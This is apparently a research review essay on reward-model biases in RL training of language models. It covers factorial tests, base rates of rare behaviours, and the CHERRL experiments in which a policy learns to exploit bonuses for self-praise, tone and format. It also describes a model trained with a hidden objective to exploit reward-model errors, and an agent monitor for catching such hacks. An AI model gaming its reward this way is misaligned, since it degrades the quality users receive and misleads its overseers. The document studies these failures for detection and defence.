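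Fein and Lamparth worked on both the re-test and the correction that did better in it. They applied the curve method with one standard setting for all five reward models, as its developers had done, but tuning it for each model might have improved its results. The only feature they measured was length, so the re-test shows that corrections can fail but not whether the pressure moved to other features.

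To find out whether other researchers had checked for this, Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. Five showed quality falling in some setting, although for two of these the evidence came from the re-test. Another 12 evaluated an optimised policy and reported an improvement, but didn't track the relevant untargeted features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in a policy's quality. None measured the effect on the policy's confidence.

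These works don't report the measurements needed to claim that a correction removed one bias without creating another. The survey doesn't show that the corrections failed, though, and a developer may be satisfied with a policy that has improved overall even if another bias has shifted slightly.

### Measuring interactions directly

Since correlation belongs to the policy, samples from the policy will reveal it. Interaction requires scores for combinations of features. The researcher makes four versions of each response, with neither feature, each feature alone, and both, and calculates

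interaction = r(both) − r(first only) − r(second only) + r(neither)

The result is zero if the two effects add together, and 5 in the example of citations and technical vocabulary. Statisticians call an experiment that crosses features this way a factorial test.

Factorial tests, which change features both separately and together, appear to be scarce for reward models and LLM judges. The edit-based studies described so far mostly change one feature at a time. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in LLM judges, also uses a separate editing instruction for each surface cue. One instruction adds explanatory phrases, another inserts an academic-style citation, and a third adds scholarly terms. A version with both the citation and the terms would show whether the pair raises a judge's score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

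*BiAxisBias* (2026) includes a factorial test, though it measures bias in language models' own answers. Its main experiment changes one factor at a time, which can't identify interactions, so it also analyses a full grid of three tasks and two options each for perspective, role and sentiment. The grid has 24 combinations, and the 33,600 responses from seven language models average 200 per combination for each model. The largest interaction between two factors was between task and sentiment, and its size varied about sixfold across models. The paper presents these figures as descriptions of the chosen conditions, so they don't indicate how common interactions are, but they suggest that an interaction measured in one model may be much weaker in another.

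Other studies vary the judge instead of the response. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares judges that differ in settings such as the underlying model, the prompt and the rating scale. Changing one setting altered the measured toxicity bias by an average of 0.15 to 0.19 points, while two arbitrarily chosen judges differed by 0.22. These averages can't show whether the settings interact. The 0.22 difference is smaller than the sum of the single-setting differences, but additive effects that partly cancelled out would also produce that result.

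*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses the term "cross-bias interactions" for the side effects of correcting a judge. One correction is to have the judge compare each pair of responses in both orders, to counter a preference for whichever comes first. This changed style bias by at most 0.06 and verbosity bias by at most 0.16. But GPT-4o's agreement with human judgements on about 200 deliberately difficult comparisons fell from 73% to 62%, and two of the other three judges also agreed with people significantly less often. Correcting reward models has a similar problem, in that the correction does harm outside the bias it targets. These results don't show whether a judge's preferences for two features interact.

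### Counting the combinations

Researchers can edit several features at once to test how they interact. This works well for a few features, but the number of versions grows quickly, since k features have 2^k combinations. A researcher who only wants the interactions between pairs needs just the unedited version, one version for each feature edited alone, and one for each pair edited together.

| Features | Pairs | Versions needed for all pairs | Versions needed for all combinations |
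|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 32 |
| 10 | 45 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 105 | 121 | 32,768 |

At the price Reber and colleagues paid for rewrites, testing all pairs of Jiang and colleagues' 15 features on 1,000 responses would cost about $140, and testing every combination would cost about $39,000. Testing pairs is affordable, but it would miss a bonus that requires three features together. There are 455 possible triples among the 15 features.

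The researcher can reduce the work further by giving each response one random combination of features and fitting a regression with a term for each feature and each pair. For 15 features, the regression has 121 coefficients, and a few thousand scored responses might be enough to estimate them adequately if the interactions are large.

An interaction combines four noisy scores, while a simple edit effect combines two, so measuring it to the same precision takes about twice as many responses. Testing 105 pairs at the usual 5% threshold will also produce about five false alarms if no interactions exist. With each additional edit, the rewriter may also change something else. Adding a citation, technical vocabulary and a confident tone to a casual answer may leave little of the original.

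Developers can also correct several features at once. The order makes no difference if they fit a linear approximation and subtract several of its terms from the same reward, but it can matter if they use different methods or re-estimate the weights after each step. Lamparth and colleagues warn that removing several related features together may also remove useful information, and that a policy can still exploit features outside the list. They recommend that developers claim only to have found no substitution among the features they measured.

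Joint edits also don't measure how often the policy produces each of the four versions, and without that, the versions' scores don't determine whether a feature will become more or less common. Suppose each feature still appears in 20% of responses, but the policy never uses both in the same response. It then receives only the penalties for using one feature without the other, and at β = 1 each feature falls to about 10% of responses.

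## Behaviours the policy rarely or never produces

Edits let a researcher score behaviours that the policy rarely produces. Even a large bonus for such a behaviour has almost no effect at first, because of the p(1 − p) factor. The later effect depends on why the behaviour is rare.

Sometimes the policy can't produce a behaviour even when asked. A small model that can't prove a hard theorem won't learn to do so just because proofs score well. In other cases the policy can produce the behaviour when asked but doesn't do so unprompted. A chatbot can end an answer with a blessing on request, yet may not do so once in ten thousand answers to programming questions. Other behaviours are merely uncommon. If the policy praises itself in one response out of a thousand, a long training run will contain hundreds of examples.

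To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to measure how often the policy produces the behaviour when asked and how often the behaviour appears unasked in ordinary responses. Neither rate can show that a behaviour has a probability of exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives some probability to every token, and so to every finite response that the sampling rules allow. In a forecast, "never" therefore has to mean never in the number of samples that training will use.

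### How many samples a training run contains

Suppose a run has 600 steps with 512 responses each, or 307,200 responses in total. If each response shows the behaviour with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)^307,200

| Base rate | Expected examples in the run | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 307 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 31 | over 99.9% |
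| 1 in 100,000 | 3.1 | 95% |
| 1 in a million | 0.31 | 26% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.03 | 3% |

A single example wouldn't make the behaviour common, because PPO and GRPO limit how far one update can go. With the common clip range of 0.2, raising a token's probability by more than about 20% in one update doesn't improve the objective any further. If the behaviour depends on one unlikely token, raising its probability from one in a million to one in five at that rate would take about 67 updates, each with at least one example of the behaviour. This is a rough estimate because updates can overshoot the limit and training on similar responses can also raise the token's probability.

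Once examples appear regularly, a much rarer behaviour takes only moderately longer to become common. With a constant reward gap, each small step multiplies the behaviour's odds by about the same factor, so the time to reach a given rate depends on the logarithm of the starting odds. A behaviour that starts at 0.01% is a hundred times rarer than one that starts at 1%, but it takes only about 2.4 times as long to reach 20%.

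The same arithmetic applies to audits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues based their forecasts on 3,200 responses from each starting policy. If a feature appears in none of 3,200 independent samples, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.09%, and at that rate a run of 307,200 responses would contain almost 300 examples. An audit of this size that finds no examples therefore can't show that the behaviour won't appear during training. To rule out every behaviour that training is likely to sample, a developer would need about as many responses as the training run generates.

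### The same bonus for different features

Wang, Hao and colleagues directly tested how much the feature matters by giving every feature the same bonus. In their set-up, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. One judge marked each response against a rubric. A second judge checked for one feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present.

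The experiment had eight settings, with four features tested on each of two datasets, VerInstruct and HealthBench. The features were word choice (such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a closing "feel free" on HealthBench), tone (a blessing or a polite, reassuring close), self-praise and a rigid three-part format. A perfect edit-based test would have measured a sensitivity of 0.5 in every setting, apart from any effect of the edit on the rubric score.

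The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. Wang, Hao and colleagues dated the onset of each exploit using two smoothed measures, the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset date. The thresholds for the average bonus were 16–24% of its maximum, so at least about a fifth of responses were earning the bonus by the recorded onset, which may be long after the first response that earned it.

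The table also shows an odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful responses. The last column gives Qwen3-4B's success rate over 300 attempts when a prompt asked for the feature.

| Dataset and feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Success when asked |
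|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 1.02 | 98.67% |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 0.91 | 100% |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 1.09 | 100% |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 0.86 | 66% |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 95% |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 95% |
| VerInstruct, tone | none | – | 98.67% |
| HealthBench, format | none | – | 66% |

The policy took longest to adopt self-praise, which on both datasets was more common in its unsuccessful answers, as in the earlier example of a policy that mostly praises weak work. Wang, Hao and colleagues conclude that a policy takes longer to discover a feature that rarely accompanies success. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83. With so few runs, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and two of the six runs involve the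 same feature.

They also repeated two of the settings with other bonuses, and those runs weaken the conclusion.

| Bonus | VerInstruct format: onset | VerInstruct format: odds ratio | HealthBench words: onset | HealthBench words: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 316 | 0.88 | 133 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 301 | 0.86 | 91 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 262 | 0.95 | 70 | 0.87 |

With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the format has the higher odds ratio but takes much longer to catch on, contrary to Wang, Hao and colleagues' claim that the relationship holds at every bonus. If the odds ratio covers only the first 30 steps, this happens at all three bonuses. Something besides the link with success must have delayed the format, and the format's difficulty is an obvious candidate.

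As with the format on VerInstruct, the size of the bonus made little difference to how fast the favoured words spread on HealthBench once the policy was using them. They went from 20% to 60% of responses in 29 steps with a bonus of 0.3, 18 steps with 0.5 and 20 steps with 1.0. Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute the format's much slower spread to the policy's 66% success rate when asked to produce it. That may be right, but a policy with that success rate can go well beyond the 30% it had reached by about step 310.

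The most informative result is that Qwen3-4B never exploited the tone bonus on VerInstruct. It can produce the favoured tone almost every time when asked, and the same bonus led it to do so on HealthBench within 68 steps, so neither the size of the bonus nor the policy's ability can explain the difference. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that polite closings are too rare in answers to VerInstruct's prompts, and that the policy might find them in a much longer run. Good wishes do come more naturally after medical advice. Another possibility is that a polite closing breaks some of VerInstruct's instructions and so lowers the rubric score. Counting these closings in the starting policy's responses, and comparing the rubric scores of responses with and without them, would help to separate the two explanations.

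The policy was late to exploit the bonus for self-praise, but this exploit did the most damage on both datasets. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without any bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. With the bonus for tone, which it exploited nearly 400 steps sooner, it scored 43.2. In the VerInstruct runs, self-praise reduced the score on a separate instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7. A developer who stopped a trial run after 400 steps would have missed the self-praise exploit on both datasets.

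These results come from one policy with four billion parameters, and the relationship with the odds ratio rests on six runs. They are still strong evidence against forecasting exploitation from sensitivity alone, because the same bonus's effects ranged from a takeover within 100 steps to no exploitation.

### A preference that hardly reached the policy

Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, measured both a reward model's preference for behaviours that a policy would almost never show unprompted and the resulting change in the policy. They wanted to detect whether a company trains on documents its customers upload. An auditor puts a marker in a document and adds an instruction to the query to insert an odd string, such as "ZXYPRKLMQST", if the marker is present. The auditor then tends to give better feedback to answers that contain the string. If the company trains on these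 conversations with the documents included, its reward model should learn to prefer the string when the marker is present.

Chen and colleagues simulated this with markers in 1% of the training examples. When the document had the marker, the reward model scored answers containing the string 0.48 points higher on one dataset and 0.53 points higher on the other. In the trained policies, the marker raised the string's log-probability by only about 0.08 and 0.12 nats. Chen and colleagues divide these log-probability increases by the score increases and conclude that about 17–23% of the preference reached the policy. They describe reinforcement learning as a lossy channel and call the loss consistent with the KL penalty.

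The percentage of the reward preference that "reached the policy" has little meaning, because the preference and the change in log-probability have different units. If a developer doubled every reward and also doubled β, the best policy would stay the same, but the percentage would halve.

The KL penalty also can't account for a change this small. At the KL-regularised optimum, the log-probability of a response changes by its reward divided by β, minus a constant for the prompt. Chen and colleagues balanced the average rewards for examples with and without the marker, so the two constants should be similar while the string is still rare. Their default β was 0.04 for GRPO and 0.01 for PPO, so a preference of 0.48 would correspond to a change of 12 nats for GRPO or 48 for PPO. Twelve nats would make the string about 160,000 times more likely, while 0.08 nats makes it 8% more likely. The rise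 would be limited in practice because a probability can't exceed one, but a penalty this weak wouldn't have stopped the policy from making the string much more likely than it did.

More likely, the policy had too little practice. It went through the data once, and only one example in a hundred contained the marker. Chen and colleagues note in an appendix that GRPO can't reinforce the string unless the policy first writes it, which is why their queries asked for it. In the final test they added the marker to the document but left the query unchanged, so the policy also had to generalise to queries that didn't ask for the string.

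The effect on the policy was clear when 1% of examples contained markers, weaker at 0.5% and close to zero at 0.1%. The policy may have had too little practice at the lower rates, but the reward model was also trained on fewer marked examples and may have learned a weaker preference. Training the policy for longer against the same reward model, or changing only β, would show which explanation is right.

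Even the small shift helped the audit. Chen and colleagues trained 100 policies on each dataset, half of them on conversations that included the documents. On the first dataset, the test identified 67% of the policies trained with the documents and wrongly flagged at most 10% of the others. Some policies showed a strong signal and others none, perhaps partly because they differed in how often they happened to write the string during training.

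### Whether reinforcement learning extends a policy's range

If training can only make existing behaviours more common, a large enough sample from the starting policy would contain every behaviour that training on a reward could produce. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether training is limited in this way, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. They usually measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

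Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some others.

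A model might reach correct answers by luck if given enough attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They checked 25 questions per model, chosen from the hardest ones it could answer in one benchmark. The base model gave at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of its questions, and the trained model for 23. The researchers concede that even random text would succeed given an astronomically large number of attempts, but the base models needed no more than about a thousand.

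The main counterexample came from ProRL, a recipe for long training runs. It periodically resets the reference policy so that the KL penalty stops pulling the policy back to its starting point. Its developers argue that training expands what a model can do in areas where the base model had little training. Wu, Xuan and colleagues tested this by comparing which questions a 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model and its starting model could solve, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question.

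| | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solved | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only the trained model solved | 9 | 39 |
| Only the starting model solved | 62 | 113 |
| Neither solved | 127 | 666 |

The trained model solved 48 questions that the starting model did not, and failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Random variation can't explain this imbalance, because it would produce about as many gains as losses if both models had the same chance of solving each question. Most of the gains were outside mathematics, as ProRL's developers would expect, but the trained model lost even more questions there than it gained. The 48 gains also may not be new abilities, because a starting model that fails 4,096 times could still have a success rate of 0.07%, high enough for training to find successful examples.

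The clearest improvement was in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, the starting model succeeded on 12% of single attempts and the ProRL model on 96%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts.

Later replies accept that training needs some successful attempts to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a policy learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, so a developer has to provide some structure, such as a sequence of easier problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a policy can master simpler steps separately and then combine them into solutions that the base model never produced.

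That argument weakens the sampling limit considerably. Suppose a solution takes ten independent steps and the policy gets each one right a quarter of the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts, so a run of 307,200 responses would probably contain no complete solution. But if training on easier problems raises each step's success rate to 90%, the policy will complete the solution about 35% of the time. The same could happen with any behaviour made of parts that are individually common and rewarded.

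According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), the question remains open. The paper cites findings that base models already backtrack and check their work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. It also cites evidence that starting Qwen3's answers with a short cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the benefit of reinforcement learning. On this account, training gets the policy to do unprompted what it could already do when prompted, as happened with tone on HealthBench.

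These studies are about correct solutions, which may require hundreds of suitable tokens. A compliment takes only a few, so the studies don't show how quickly a policy would pick up a rare stylistic habit. But neither side claims that a policy can learn from a reward it never receives. A forecast for a rare behaviour should therefore also consider whether its parts, or similar behaviours, are rewarded more often.

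### Training data can change what is rare

Other kinds of training can extend a policy's range, even if reinforcement learning rarely does. Yue and colleagues found that a model can acquire new reasoning patterns by learning from a stronger model's answers. Wu, Xuan and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning on text with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using the same base model and dataset. Fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of solvable problems on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved more problems with one attempt (41% against 36%), but the fine-tuned model solved more with 256 attempts (67% against 55%).

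A policy can also learn a habit from its own text. If a developer instructs a policy to end every answer with good wishes, then fine-tunes it on those answers without the instruction, the policy would probably add good wishes often, even unprompted. Qwen3-4B's 98.67% success rate for tone suggests that such answers would be easy to produce. If reinforcement learning followed, the bonus that had no effect on VerInstruct might have a large effect.

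Without an instruction to produce a behaviour, fine-tuning on selected outputs has the same limit as reinforcement learning, because the first round of samples has to include an example of the behaviour. Best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times more likely, so five rounds of selecting and fine-tuning could in principle make it about a million times more likely. Behaviours can also pass from one model to the next through generated training text, as OpenAI suspects happened with the goblins.

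Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, showed that a model can learn what to exploit by reading about it. They built the model for a game in which teams of researchers tried to discover its hidden objective. They first used documents to teach it about errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model then showed other behaviours that it had been taught reward models favour, including some that its training had never reinforced. A base rate measured before such training can therefore be a poor guide to the policy's later behaviour. Because Marks and colleagues produced this effect deliberately, their result doesn't show how often ordinary training data would do the same.

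In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use a stock opening by fine-tuning it on conversations in which 80% of the assistant's messages began "Sure, here is the response:". They then added the same words to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in a preference dataset, and trained reward models on the result. A standard reward model trained on the altered data was 11.4 points less accurate on altered test pairs than one trained and tested on the original data. The drop was 1.7 points for CausalRM, their own method, which tries to separate the causes of human preference from irrelevant features.

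The test measures reward models' accuracy, not how often a trained policy writes the prefix, but its set-up shows how much the starting rate could matter. If Yang and colleagues added the prefix independently to each response, pairs in which only the preferred response has it are 16 times as common as pairs in which only the rejected one does. A Bradley–Terry model that learned this pattern exactly, and had no other way to tell the responses apart, would give the prefix a bonus of log 16, or about 2.8 points. At β = 0.5, that bonus multiplies the odds of the prefix by 256. The optimal policy would use the prefix in 99.9% of responses if the starting policy used it in 80%, but in only 0.03% if the starting policy used it in one in a million.

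An edit-based test would report the same 2.8 points for both policies. For the second policy, this result would greatly overstate the immediate risk, but it would also show what could happen after one round of fine-tuning on the wrong text. Measuring only the second policy's base rate would not reveal that possibility.

### Finding behaviours that are too rare to count

If a researcher can write out a behaviour word for word, she can measure its log-probability instead of waiting for it to appear. Chen and colleagues did this for their strings. If a string has a probability of one in a million, detecting an 8% rise by counting would take more than a billion samples from each policy. With log-probabilities, she can detect the same rise using a modest number of prompts. But the probability of one sentence may fall while the feature as a whole becomes more common, so she should score a range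 of wordings at several points in training.

A developer can monitor the training logs for behaviours that nobody has thought to test. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a language model agent that compares responses from early and late in a run, looks for a suspicious change, and narrows down when it began. The agent has access to the total reward but not the hidden bonus. On the six hacked runs, its estimates of when the change began were off by 20 steps on average, at a cost of about five cents per run. Two simpler monitors, which examined sampled responses and their reasoning one step at a time, each missed three of the six exploits. The comparison didn't include the two runs without an exploit, so it doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms.
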